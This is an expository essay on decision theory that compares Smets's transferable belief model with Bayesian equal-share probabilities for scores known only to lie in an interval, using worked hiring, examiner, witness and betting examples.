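# Should a Score Known Only to Lie in an Interval Get Equal Probabilities? The Transferable Belief Model and Probability Compared

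## A score known only to lie in an interval

A degree of belief is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. In the standard account, Bayesian probability theory, degrees of belief are probabilities. The person divides a total of 1 among the possible answers to a question and revises the shares as evidence comes in. Assigning the shares is harder when the evidence leaves a few possible answers and no reason to prefer one. Suppose an assessor marks a job candidate on a scale from 1 to 5 and says only that the mark is "2 or 3". Probabilists usually give each value a probability of one half. Philippe Smets of the Université Libre de Bruxelles proposed the transferable belief model (TBM), in which the whole belief stays on the pair "2 or 3" and a person divides it only when a bet or other decision requires probabilities.

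*Assessing the value of a candidate* (1999), by Dubois, Grabisch, Prade and Smets, applies both treatments to an imagined hiring problem. A company is hiring for its marketing department, and four directors score the candidate on six criteria, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). On learning capacity, the marketing director answers "2 to 3", the human resources director "2 to 4" and the production director "4". The finance director answers "1 to 5", which rules out nothing. An answer may be vague because it is unclear how well the candidate meets the criterion, or because the director isn't competent to judge it.

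Dubois and colleagues calculated an overall score once with the TBM and once with possibility theory, which ranks values as more or less possible and can do without numbers. They made no Bayesian calculation, but in their closing remarks they compared the TBM with a probability approach. They wrote that the TBM uses the data as given and adds no "extraneous data", such as the equal probabilities that a probability approach would assign to the individual scores in a "non-degenerated interval", one containing more than one possible score.

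They did not argue the point further there, but Smets took it up in a companion paper at the same conference, *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (1999). He wrote that people turn to belief functions when some of the data that a probability analysis needs are missing, and that the whole argument is about how to handle the missing data. Probabilists usually fill the gap with assumptions such as equal probabilities or independence. Smets conceded that where those assumptions are close to the truth, the probabilistic answer is often optimal and belief functions are useless, but he thought belief functions were more robust when the assumptions are wrong. He was therefore criticizing these assumptions rather than probability as a whole. A Bayesian who splits "2 or 3" evenly is applying the principle of indifference, an extra rule that the probability calculus does not require, which gives equal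 probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to choose between.

### Two ways of writing down "2 or 3"

The transferable belief model and probability theory both start from a frame, the list of mutually exclusive answers among which a person distributes belief. Here the frame is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. A probability distribution gives each member a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers add up to 1, and the probability of a set is the sum over its members. If the score is known only to be 2 or 3, the principle of indifference gives each of those scores probability 1/2 and the rest 0. The set {1, 2} then has probability 1/2, since score 1 has probability 0.

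In the TBM a person may place belief on sets as well as on single answers. The belief mass of a set A, written m(A), is the part of one's belief, out of a total of 1, that supports A and no smaller set. If a score is known only to be 2 or 3, then m({2, 3}) = 1 and every other set has mass 0. Denœux, in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), describes such information as certain but imprecise. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which all the mass lies on single answers.

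Two further numbers follow for every set. The belief in A, bel(A), is the mass that supports A, which means the total mass of the non-empty sets lying wholly inside A. The plausibility of A, pl(A), is the mass that does not exclude A, the total for all sets that share at least one member with it. On the report "2 or 3":

| Set | Belief | Plausibility | Probability with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
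| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A belief of 0 in score 2 means that the assessor has given it no specific support, not that the assessor disbelieves it. The belief in "not 2" is also 0, whereas in probability theory a 0 for score 2 would force a 1 for "not 2". If an assessor instead tossed a fair coin between 2 and 3 and recorded the result, half the mass would lie on {2} and half on {3}, and belief and plausibility would both be 1/2 for each score. Someone who works with equal probabilities would assign 1/2 to each score for both the coin and the vague assessor, but Smets's notation distinguishes the two cases.

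For decisions he needs probabilities all the same. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, distinguished a credal level, where people hold beliefs as belief functions, from a pignistic level, where they act on probabilities (the Latin *pignus* is a wager). The pignistic probability of an answer comes from dividing each mass equally among the members of its set and adding up the shares that fall to that answer:

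BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of members of A. (If some mass has ended up on the empty set, one also divides by the mass that has not.) Smets derived the formula from a few axioms, the main one being about averaging beliefs. For "2 or 3" it gives 1/2 and 1/2. The answers in question are those of the betting frame, the list of answers on which a person can place stakes separately, and Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, made the dependence on that list explicit.

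*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) still uses the formula. For one yes/no question, the evidence gives "yes" a belief of 0.74 and a pignistic probability of 0.83. The extra 0.09 is half of the mass that supports neither answer.

### Learning more, and betting

When new evidence rules out some of the scores, Bayesian conditioning drops them and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In Dempster's conditioning, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, each mass moves to those members of its set that are still possible. If the score turns out not to be 3, all the mass on {2, 3} moves to {2}. The transferable belief model is named after this transfer of mass.

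A Dutch book is a collection of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial, who will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

A person who used the beliefs in the table as prices would be no better off. They would sell $1 tickets on score 2 and on score 3 for nothing, buy a $1 ticket on the pair for $1, and lose $1 whatever the score. Pignistic probabilities avoid this because they obey the probability axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that betting rates that obey the axioms never allow a guaranteed loss if the bets are suitably limited, for example to a finite number. Combinations of bets placed before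 and after some scores are ruled out need a separate argument.

### One certain interval: the same bets

Suppose for now that the human resources director's "2 to 4" is certainly right. A Bayesian who follows the principle of indifference gives each of the three scores a probability of 1/3. A follower of Smets puts mass 1 on the set {2, 3, 4} and, when betting, also gives each score 1/3. Both would pay up to $10 for a ticket that returns $30 if the score is 2.

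Now both learn that the score is not 4. The Bayesian rescales the probabilities of 2 and 3 from 1/3 to 1/2 each. The follower of Smets moves the whole mass to {2, 3} and divides it equally between the two scores. The ticket is worth $15 to both.

This holds for any interval. If it contains n scores and k of them remain possible, Bayesian conditioning gives each of the k scores (1/n) / (k/n) = 1/k, and the TBM divides a mass of 1 equally among them, which also gives 1/k. If no score remains possible, Bayesian conditioning has no probability left to rescale, while the TBM moves all the mass to the empty set. Smets took the mass on the empty set as a measure of conflict in the evidence.

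So when the score is certain to lie in a single interval and the frame is fixed, the equal probabilities criticized in the 1999 remark make no one's bets worse. This agreement depends on the Bayesian having chosen equal probabilities. A Bayesian who thought low scores likelier and started from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would bet differently from the beginning, and would hold 0.625 and 0.375 once score 4 was ruled out.

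### The examiner example

The case is different when only part of the belief is assigned to the interval. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two examiners marks a candidate, and we aren't told the result. Examiner A would give the candidate a 1. Examiner B would give a 2 or a 3, and nothing indicates which. What is the candidate's score?

The frame is {1, 2, 3}. We know the probability of each answer to one question (which examiner?), and each answer is linked to a set of answers to another question (which score?). Cuzzolin gives the general form of this construction in *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), where the mass of a set of scores is the probability of the answers to the first question that are linked to exactly that set. Heads is linked to {1} and tails to {2, 3}, so m({1}) = 1/2 and m({2, 3}) = 1/2. Smets did not require masses to come from a coin or any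 other chance process, but these do, which makes them hard to dispute.

| Set | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The belief in {1, 2} includes only the half that lies on {1}, while the plausibility also includes the half on {2, 3}, because {1, 2} and {2, 3} share score 2. The pignistic probabilities of scores 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

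A Bayesian who splits examiner B's half evenly reaches the same three numbers, so the opening bets still agree. Then someone reports that the score is not 3. The Bayesian rescales the probabilities of scores 1 and 2 from 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3. In the TBM, the half on {2, 3} moves to {2}, leaving 1/2 on each remaining score. A ticket that pays $30 if the score is 1 is now worth $20 to the Bayesian and $15 to someone using the TBM. They had the same information throughout but disagree on whether the news about score 3 is evidence about the coin.

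Equal probabilities also depend on how the scores are grouped. If the report is again just "2 or 3" and the company divides score 3 into "3 minus" and "3 plus", equal probabilities over the finer list reduce the probability of score 2 from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the candidate. The pignistic probability also falls to 1/3, because the betting frame has changed, but the belief in score 2 stays at 0 and its plausibility at 1. Smets could therefore say that the bets had changed without any change in belief. Someone who uses the same probabilities for both belief and betting can't make this defence.

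The hiring case requires merging several reports. The TBM does this with Dempster's rule of combination, which intersects the sets from separate sources and multiplies their masses. When each report gives an interval with certainty, the result matches the Bayesian one. The answers "2 to 3" and "2 to 4" intersect in {2, 3}, which gets mass 1, so scores 2 and 3 each have a betting probability of 1/2. A Bayesian who multiplies the two equal-share distributions and rescales also gets 1/2 for each. But if two separate sources each supply the masses of the examiner example for the same score, the results differ. Dempster's rule, after rescaling for the conflict between the sources, leaves score 1 at 1/2, while multiplying and rescaling the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 raises it to 2/3.

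The directors' answers cannot all be treated as certain, because the production director's 4 lies outside "2 to 3". Dubois and colleagues therefore let a director be wrong by one point and discounted each answer for reliability. Their paper closes with the remark about equal probabilities, but its own example combines several reports, each carrying only part of the belief. In that situation, the choice of method can change the answer.

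### Four positions

Smets keeps the belief on the interval as a whole, revises it by Dempster's conditioning, and computes pignistic probabilities only when a decision is needed. A Bayesian who follows the principle of indifference gives the values equal probabilities at once and uses the same probabilities for belief, revision and betting.

Other Bayesians also insist on a single distribution but see no reason for it to be even. According to Denœux's review, Leonard Savage argued that a rational decision maker always acts on some subjective probabilities. Someone who thinks examiner B marks harshly might therefore put 0.35 on score 2 and 0.15 on score 3. The last group, which includes Henry Kyburg and Peter Walley, uses the set of all distributions that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. In the examiner example, these distributions put 1/2 on score 1 and split the other half between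 scores 2 and 3 in any proportion, so score 2 may have any probability from 0 to 1/2.

The end points of that range are the belief and the plausibility in the table, which has led many readers to treat the TBM as a theory about sets of probabilities. But a follower of Smets conditions by moving masses, while a person with a set of probabilities conditions every distribution in it by Bayes' rule, which *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 1999) calls extended conditioning. The bets differ too. On Walley's reading, the lowest probability is the most a person would pay for a $1 ticket, with no obligation to sell at that price. In the examiner example, that person would pay nothing for a ticket on score 2, while a follower of Smets would pay 25 cents.

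## Keeping the belief on the interval: the transferable belief model

Smets thought that people need one set of numbers to record what their evidence supports and another to choose among bets, and that the two can differ. In his view, a person can therefore have a belief of 0 in score 2 and still pay 25 cents for a $1 ticket on it without being inconsistent.

### Holding a belief and acting on it

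In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990), Smets accepted the Dutch book argument for bets without reservation. He agreed that anyone who has to choose needs probabilities and should use them to maximize expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). But he denied that the probabilities a person bets with must also describe that person's opinion. People hold many opinions on which they never act, and an argument about bets does not apply to those.

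The TBM uses pignistic probabilities only for the decision that requires them, and applies new evidence to the masses.

In the transferable belief model, a belief isn't a betting price, so something else must determine whether someone's belief is 0.7 or 0.6. In his 2000 overview, Smets agreed that studying beliefs apart from decisions would be useless, because nobody could then assess their values. He thought that bets reveal beliefs, but that a single bet isn't enough. The price of a ticket on a set varies with the betting frame, and the belief in the set is the lower limit of that price over all frames.

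In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (1990), Smets rejected reading that floor as a lower bound on some unknown probability. To claim that a probability distribution exists over the answers, he wrote, "is in itself already an information". In the examiner example, the coin gives each examiner a probability of 1/2. Nothing comparable gives a probability for examiner B's choice between 2 and 3, so Smets did not assume even an unknown probability there.

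This is not yet a problem for a Bayesian who takes probabilities to be degrees of confidence. On that view, the probability of score 2 measures the bettor's confidence, not a hidden fact about examiner B, and one can always ask a person to bet. Smets needed reasons to think that confidence itself is not always divided among single answers.

### No more support than the evidence gives

One reason to keep the belief on the interval is the principle of minimal commitment, under which no set gets more support than the evidence justifies. Klawonn and Smets (1992) placed this principle at the core of the TBM in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*. In their example there are three possible answers, a, b and c. You are ready to adopt a colleague's opinions, but you know only that the colleague has a belief of 0.3 in a and of 0.5 in "b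 or c". Many mass assignments fit these numbers. For example, the 0.5 could lie on b alone, and the remaining 0.2 could lie on "a or b". The cautious assignment puts 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on the whole frame, {a, b, c}. No other assignment that fits gives any set a smaller belief.

The report "2 or 3" requires only a belief of 1 in the pair. Putting half the mass on each score meets that requirement, as does putting 0.9 on score 2 and 0.1 on score 3, or the whole mass on the set {2, 3}. Only the last gives neither score any support of its own. The 1999 complaint about extraneous data follows directly, because the assessor supplied support for the pair, and splitting it evenly adds a support of 1/2 for each score.

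Probabilists also have a rule of caution, the maximum entropy principle. Among the probability distributions that fit the evidence, they choose the one that spreads probability most evenly. For "2 or 3", this gives 1/2 to each score. The two principles differ mainly in the options they allow, and Klawonn and Smets thought them close in spirit. A probability distribution must place a total of 1 on single scores, so the most cautious one is the even one. Smets also allowed mass on sets of scores, which makes a more cautious option available.

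A Bayesian can object to the way Smets measured caution. One assignment is less committed than another if it gives every set at least as much plausibility and some set more. By that measure the even split and the 0.9 to 0.1 split are both fully committed, and neither is less committed than the other. Yet most people would say that someone who puts 90% on score 2 after learning only "2 or 3" has gone further beyond the evidence than someone who splits evenly. The principle therefore favours Smets only if one already accepts that putting mass on a pair of scores is a way of believing something.

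Smets acknowledged that the principle also gives no answer in some cases. Suppose you learn that a colleague has a belief of 1/2 in either score 2 or score 3, but you don't know which of the two scores the belief is in. You could put 1/2 on {2} or 1/2 on {3}, with the rest on the whole frame. Neither choice is less committed than the other, so you need another criterion to choose between them.

### The witness and the extra 0.15

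Smets gave a murder case in which the two approaches produce different numbers from the same testimony. A witness says that the killer is male. You give the testimony a reliability of 0.7, and beforehand you believed equally in a male and a female killer. A probabilist reasons that if the witness is reliable the killer is certainly male, and that if not the probability is still 1/2:

1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

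The TBM assigns 0.7 to {male} and the remaining 0.3 to the whole frame {male, female}, because an unreliable witness tells you nothing about the killer. "Male" then has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1, and "female" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3.

Smets called the 0.7 the justified component of the probability and the extra 0.15 its random component. The 0.15 is half of the 0.3 probability that the testimony is worthless. He argued that it would be relevant to belief only if a random process had picked the murderer from a population that was half male. There was no such process, so he left it out.

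A Bayesian will answer that the 0.15 is the bettor's opinion about the killer if the witness is worthless, and has nothing to do with random selection. In the example, the bettor began with equal belief in both sexes, so discarding the testimony should return the bettor to that opinion rather than to having none. A Bayesian who also knew that men commit, say, 90% of murders would use that too and get 0.7 + 0.27 = 0.97. Smets held that figures about the population of killers were irrelevant, and pointed out that a court may not convict on them. But that rule only concerns what may count against a defendant. A detective deciding whom to look for would be foolish to ignore the figure, and the TBM allows a person to add it as further evidence.

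Smets makes a better point when he notes that a probability of 0.85 can describe very different situations. It would also be the probability of "male" if someone had drawn the killer's name by lot from a list of 85 men and 15 women. In the TBM the belief is 0.85 for the lottery and 0.7 for the witness, so it shows how much of the 0.85 comes from evidence. A Bayesian can also keep the two situations apart, but needs more than one number to do it, namely joint probabilities for whether the witness is reliable and whether the killer is male. Learning that the witness was nowhere near the scene then lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.5, while in the lottery it changes nothing.

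The difference disappears in betting. The pignistic formula gives half of the 0.3 to "male", so a follower of Smets will pay up to 85 cents for a $1 ticket, like the Bayesian. The same happens with an interval score from an assessor who is only partly reliable. If you trust the report "2 or 3" to degree 0.7, you assign 0.7 to {2, 3} and 0.3 to the set of all five scores. Your belief in the pair is then 0.7, and its pignistic probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.82. A Bayesian who spreads the 0.3 evenly over the five scores also gets 0.82.

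### Three unread propositions

Smets's most direct argument against equal probabilities concerns total ignorance, in which a person knows the list of possible answers and nothing else. The finance director's "1 to 5" is an example. In the TBM, such a person puts the whole mass on the frame, so every smaller set has a belief of 0. Smets argued that no other assignment correctly represents total ignorance.

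You have three sheets of paper labelled A, B and C, each with a proposition you haven't read, and you know that exactly one of the propositions is true. Nothing distinguishes the labels, so you believe in each sheet to the same degree, α. Smets added that you have no reason to believe in C more or less than in "A or B", so your belief in "A or B" is also α. Any mass that supports A or supports B also supports "A or B", so the belief in "A or B" is at least α + α. Since α is then at least 2α, it must be 0. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so the whole mass has to lie on {A, B, C}. Equal probabilities would give each sheet 1/3 and "A or B" 2/3, so no probability distribution meets both conditions.

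A Bayesian will refuse to treat C and "A or B" as equally credible, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true and also whenever B is. If A and C are equally credible and B has any chance of being true, "A or B" is more credible than C. Offered a free ticket on C or a free ticket on "A or B", anyone would take the ticket on "A or B", including a follower of Smets, since the pignistic probabilities are 1/3 for C and 2/3 for "A or B".

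Smets can defend his premise by taking belief to mean justified support. No evidence supports C and none supports "A or B", so belief in each is equal, at zero. But the argument gives a Bayesian who uses the word "belief" differently no reason to adopt this meaning. It works better as an explanation of what Smets meant by belief than as a proof that others should mean the same.

The premise is still attractive because you don't know what is on the sheets. A might be "the score is 2", B "the score is 3" and C "the score is 1, 4 or 5". The number of sheets depends on how somebody divided up the possibilities, so it is poor evidence about which one is true. But if someone shuffled the sheets before labelling them, the true proposition had a 1/3 chance of getting the label C, whatever the sheets contain, and a follower of Smets would put a mass of 1/3 on each. The two sides disagree only when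 there was no shuffle, because the Bayesian treats ignorance about the labels as if there had been one.

The argument also needs at least three possible answers. If the report is "2 or 3", symmetry shows only that the two scores have equal belief, which could be any number from 0 to 1/2. There is no third score to compare with the pair, so Smets has to use minimal commitment to set both beliefs to 0.

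### Deriving the betting probabilities

Someone who holds masses on sets still has to turn them into prices. There are many ways to do this, and Smets wanted to show that only one is rational. In an example from his 2000 overview, two friends, G and J, will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy one drink (coke, wine or beer), and you want it to be the one your visitor will ask for.

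Suppose you are sure that G will want coke or wine but have no idea which. For J, you have a mass of 0.7 on beer and 0.3 on the whole frame. You could compute the betting probabilities for each friend and average them with equal weights, since the coin is fair. Or you could first average your beliefs about the two friends into a belief about "the visitor" and compute betting probabilities from that.

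| | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, betting probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| J, betting probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Computed from the averaged masses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The averaged masses are 0.5 on {coke, wine}, 0.35 on {beer} and 0.15 on all three drinks. Either way you buy beer. Smets required that the two routes always agree, whatever the beliefs and whatever the bias of the coin. This is the linearity axiom. If Γ is the rule that turns a belief function into betting probabilities, then

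Γ(α bel₁ + (1 − α) bel₂) = α Γ(bel₁) + (1 − α) Γ(bel₂) for every α from 0 to 1.

The requirement rules out reasonable alternatives. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes one that makes the probability of each answer proportional to its plausibility. Voorbraak defended this rule, as did Cobb and Shenoy later. With the beliefs above, it gives beer 0.31 if you treat the friends separately and then average, and 0.28 if you average the beliefs first. Under this rule, you would also bring home coke or wine.

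Smets added two axioms that he considered hardly open to dispute. Anonymity means that swapping two answers in the beliefs swaps their betting probabilities and changes nothing else. The impossible-event axiom gives an impossible answer a probability of zero.

The pignistic formula can be derived one set at a time. Any assignment of masses is a weighted average of simpler assignments, each with its whole mass on one set, and the weights are the masses themselves. The belief about the visitor, for example, is 0.5 of "certainly coke or wine", 0.35 of "certainly beer" and 0.15 of "certainly one of the three". By linearity, the betting probabilities are the same weighted average, so we only need to find them for a single set A that certainly contains the answer. Answers outside A are impossible and get zero. Swapping any two members of A leaves the belief unchanged, so by anonymity they have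 equal probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, each member gets 1/|A|. Averaging these probabilities over the sets, weighted by mass, gives the formula.

Smets's 1990 proof was longer because he wanted it to cover every measure of belief that never falls when a set grows, including possibility measures. Others had already proposed equal division as an intuitive solution, and he was justifying it. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, the formula is mathematically identical to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a coalition's gains among its members.

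### Does expected utility force the averaging?

Critics have focused on linearity because anonymity and the impossible-event axiom look harmless. Smets (2005) returned to it in *Decision Making in the TBM*, arguing that it is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of his own work, he described the paper as proof that the pignistic transformation is "compulsory". The example of the visiting friend suggests why expected utility matters here. A person who maximizes it values a coin toss between two prospects at the average of their values, so their choice of drink can't depend on the order of the arithmetic.

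*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) contains a sharp reply. It calls Smets's derivation of linearity "not very compelling" and develops a rival theory from weaker axioms. In the simplest version of that theory, the value of a gamble is

the sum of m(A) × u(A) over all sets of prizes A,

where u(A) is the value to you of getting some prize from A without knowing which. Jean-Yves Jaffray had reached the same form earlier by another route. This value is linear in the masses, just as Smets wanted. But u(A) need not be the average of the prizes in A. A $1 ticket on score 2, when the report is "2 or 3", amounts to the set of prizes {$0, $1}. Smets values it at 50 cents. A cautious person could value it at nothing and somebody in between at 30 cents, and both would still average correctly over coin tosses.

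Linearity in this sense therefore determines how to average across sets, but not how to divide belief within a set. To get equal shares, Smets also needs the bettor to act on a single probability distribution over the scores, a requirement that comes from full expected utility theory. Someone who doubts that vague evidence calls for a single distribution will doubt the full theory for the same reason.

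Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows that the doubt is widespread. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the masses are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The pignistic probability of each colour is 1/3. A follower of Smets is therefore indifferent between a $100 prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black, and also between a prize for "red or yellow" and one for "black or yellow". Ellsberg found that people tend to choose red in the first comparison and "black or yellow" in the second, preferring known odds both times. As the 2019 paper points out, Smets's formula has no parameter for that preference. Smets had said that his theory described an ideal rational agent, so he could answer that these people choose badly. A Bayesian who splits the 2/3 evenly has to give the same answer, so the objection doesn't favour either view.

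Another objection in the paper does less damage than it seems to. Consider two options whose prizes depend on which of four states holds, with nothing known about the states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | $0 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Option Y | $0 | $0 | $999 | $1,000 |

X is at least as good as Y in every state and better in two of them. The possible prizes are $0, $1 and $1,000 for X and $0, $999 and $1,000 for Y. If money measures value, a bettor who applies the pignistic formula to these sets of prizes values X at $333.67 and Y at $666.33 and picks Y, which is absurd. If the bettor applies the formula to the four states instead, X is worth $500.25 and Y $499.75. The paper's argument assumes that two options with the same masses on prizes are equivalent. A follower of Smets can reject that assumption and always bet on the states, but the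 answer then depends on how one lists the states. Smets accepted this dependence on the betting frame.

### Whether the equal shares are only postponed

In the derivation, everything specific to "2 or 3" came from anonymity, which gives two scores with the same standing in the evidence the same betting probability, so each gets 1/2. This closely resembles the principle of indifference, and Smets acknowledged as much in the 1990 paper by calling his result the "generalized insufficient reason principle", insufficient reason being an older name for indifference. The formula also extends the criterion of Laplace, who treated all possibilities as equally likely when he knew nothing to tell them apart. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (Smets, 1994) considers a person who knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to a certain set. When the betting frame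 consists of the distributions themselves, his method gives the same betting probabilities as a Bayesian would get from a uniform prior over all distributions, restricted to that set.

Indifference turns a lack of reasons into a degree of belief, while anonymity restricts the later step from beliefs to prices by requiring that only the masses influence it. Any reason to favour score 2 should already have moved mass to {2}. But a Bayesian who uses indifference would likewise say that any such reason would already have changed the probabilities. When the bet comes, both approaches treat the two scores alike because nothing in the evidence separates them. Smets's calculation therefore also uses the equal shares that Dubois and colleagues called extraneous, but only when beliefs are turned into prices.

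Smets answered that a person who divides the mass only when a bet requires it never believes the resulting shares. The two halves are used only to set a price for the bet, and the mass on {2, 3} stays undivided for later reasoning. This explains the disagreement in the examiner example. A follower of Smets never held that examiner B was as likely to give a 3 as a 2, and so has no such belief to revise when score 3 is ruled out. Smets also kept two levels, even though decisions rest on probabilities, because conditioning the masses and then computing probabilities usually gives different numbers from conditioning the probabilities.

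The transferable belief model offers much less when the score is certain to lie in a single interval. On a fixed frame, it then leads to the same bets as equal probabilities, so a person's bets don't show whether they believe those probabilities. Smets keeps the unsupported equal probabilities out of the beliefs, where they might do harm later, but still uses them to set prices. Anyone who also objects to using them in prices has to give up the idea that every bet has one fair price, as Walley did.

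## Spreading probability over the interval: equal shares and unequal ones

A Bayesian who holds a single probability distribution from the outset has to explain where its shares come from. Some say that only equal shares are defensible when nothing favours either score. Others say that the words "2 or 3" aren't enough to determine the shares, and that one also needs to know how candidates usually score and how the assessor decides what to write.

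### The argument from symmetry

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out probabilities by dividing a question into cases about which we are equally undecided and counting the favourable ones. John Maynard Keynes named this reasoning the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and set conditions on its use. Our evidence must be symmetrical, so that whatever we know about one alternative has a counterpart for the other. We must also be unable to split the alternatives into further ones of the same kind. Whole marks meet this second condition as long as the company doesn't use a finer scale, such as half marks.

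When a score is known only to be 2 or 3, the argument for giving each score probability 1/2 needs three premises: your belief is a single probability distribution, it depends only on your evidence, and the evidence would be the same if the two scores were swapped. Smets used the same swapping argument for betting probabilities.

Smets rejected the first premise. Savage and other subjective Bayesians reject the second, because they allow two people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities. The third is the easiest to doubt in the hiring case. On a scale from "very bad" to "very good", 3 is the middle mark and 2 is a poor one, and anyone who has sat on a hiring panel has some idea which is more common. The two scores are interchangeable only to someone who ignores what they mean.

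*Capturing Richer Information* (2020), a paper on letting people answer survey questions with intervals, gives the example of dice, where we can be sure only that the answer lies between 2 and 12. Someone who knows nothing except that range would give each of the eleven totals a probability of 1/11. Someone who knows that the total comes from two fair dice is certain of the same interval but gives 7 a probability of 1/6 and 2 a probability of 1/36.

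### Maximum entropy

The maximum entropy principle, which Klawonn and Smets compared with minimal commitment, gives equal shares a different foundation. The physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced it in 1957. He measured how evenly a distribution spreads probability by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

which is 0 when one answer has all the probability. In Jaynes's view, a distribution with less than the highest entropy your information allows would express more certainty than that information supports.

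With two possible scores, let p be the probability of score 2. The entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope is ln((1 − p)/p). The slope is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when p is above it, so the entropy is highest at equal shares, where it is ln 2, or about 0.69. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33.

A short proof covers three or more scores. For every positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Summing over the scores with positive probability,

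H − ln n = Σ pᵢ ln(1/(n pᵢ)) ≤ Σ pᵢ (1/(n pᵢ) − 1) = Σ (1/n − pᵢ) ≤ 0.

The entropy of a distribution over n scores is at most ln n, and only the distribution with every pᵢ equal to 1/n reaches that maximum. For the three scores in "2 to 4", the maximum is ln 3, about 1.10.

Jaynes's rule gives equal shares only when the interval is all the information there is. If you also know that candidates with this report average 3.2, the highest-entropy distribution with that average gives scores 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of about 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The rule therefore allows unequal shares, provided that some stated fact accounts for them.

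Equal shares also limit how badly a forecast can do. One common penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the actual score, 0 for the other). An even split on "2 or 3" gets a penalty of 0.5 whichever score is right. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.02 if the favoured score is right and 1.62 if it isn't. Every uneven split gets more than 0.5 in one of the two cases. This argument doesn't assume that the scores are equally common. But someone who knows that 3 is twice as common as 2 can state 1/3 and 2/3 and expect an average penalty of 0.44, so the guarantee is most useful to people who know little about which score is more likely.

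A person can give each candidate equal shares without predicting an even split among many candidates. This matters for the complaint about extraneous data, which looks strongest when there are many reports. If 100 candidates have the report "2 or 3", equal shares imply that about 50 scored 2, which nobody observed, only if the 100 cases resemble independent tosses of a fair coin. A Bayesian who is unsure how common a 2 is among such candidates may instead treat every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each candidate still has a probability of 1/2 of being a 2, but the number of 2s among the 100 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. The chance that it falls between 40 and 60 is then only 21%, against 96% for the coin.

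### Equal shares in the laboratory

Equal shares are routine in measurement science. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), formed by international standards and scientific bodies, publishes the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which laboratories use to estimate how far a measured value may be from the truth. When a laboratory knows only the upper and lower bounds of a quantity, JCGM (2008) wrote, "one can only assume that it is equally probable" for the value to lie anywhere between them. This gives a rectangular distribution, which has the same density throughout the interval. If a is half the interval's width, the variance is a²/3 and the standard deviation is a/√3.

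JCGM gives the example of a handbook that lists the thermal expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree Celsius, with an error of at most 0.40. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives a standard deviation of 0.40/√3, or about 0.23 millionths. For a score between 2 and 4, half the width is 1, so the standard deviation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. This treats the score as continuous, so it could be 2.7. If only the whole marks 2, 3 and 4 are possible and each has probability 1/3, the standard deviation is √(2/3), or about 0.82. It is larger because the end marks, 2 and 4, together have probability 2/3.

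JCGM noted that sudden drops in probability at the bounds are often unphysical and that values near the middle are often more likely. In such cases it recommended a trapezoid or a triangle instead of a rectangle. For the interval from 2 to 4, a triangle gives a standard deviation of 0.41, and a normal curve with its bounds three standard deviations from the centre gives 0.33. JCGM found these figures "surprisingly similar" considering how much more information the narrower shapes require. Laboratories can tolerate a poor choice of shape because they mostly need a standard deviation to combine with other sources of error. Someone betting on where the value lies can't, because the rectangle puts 5% of the probability above 3.9 and the triangle only 0.5%.

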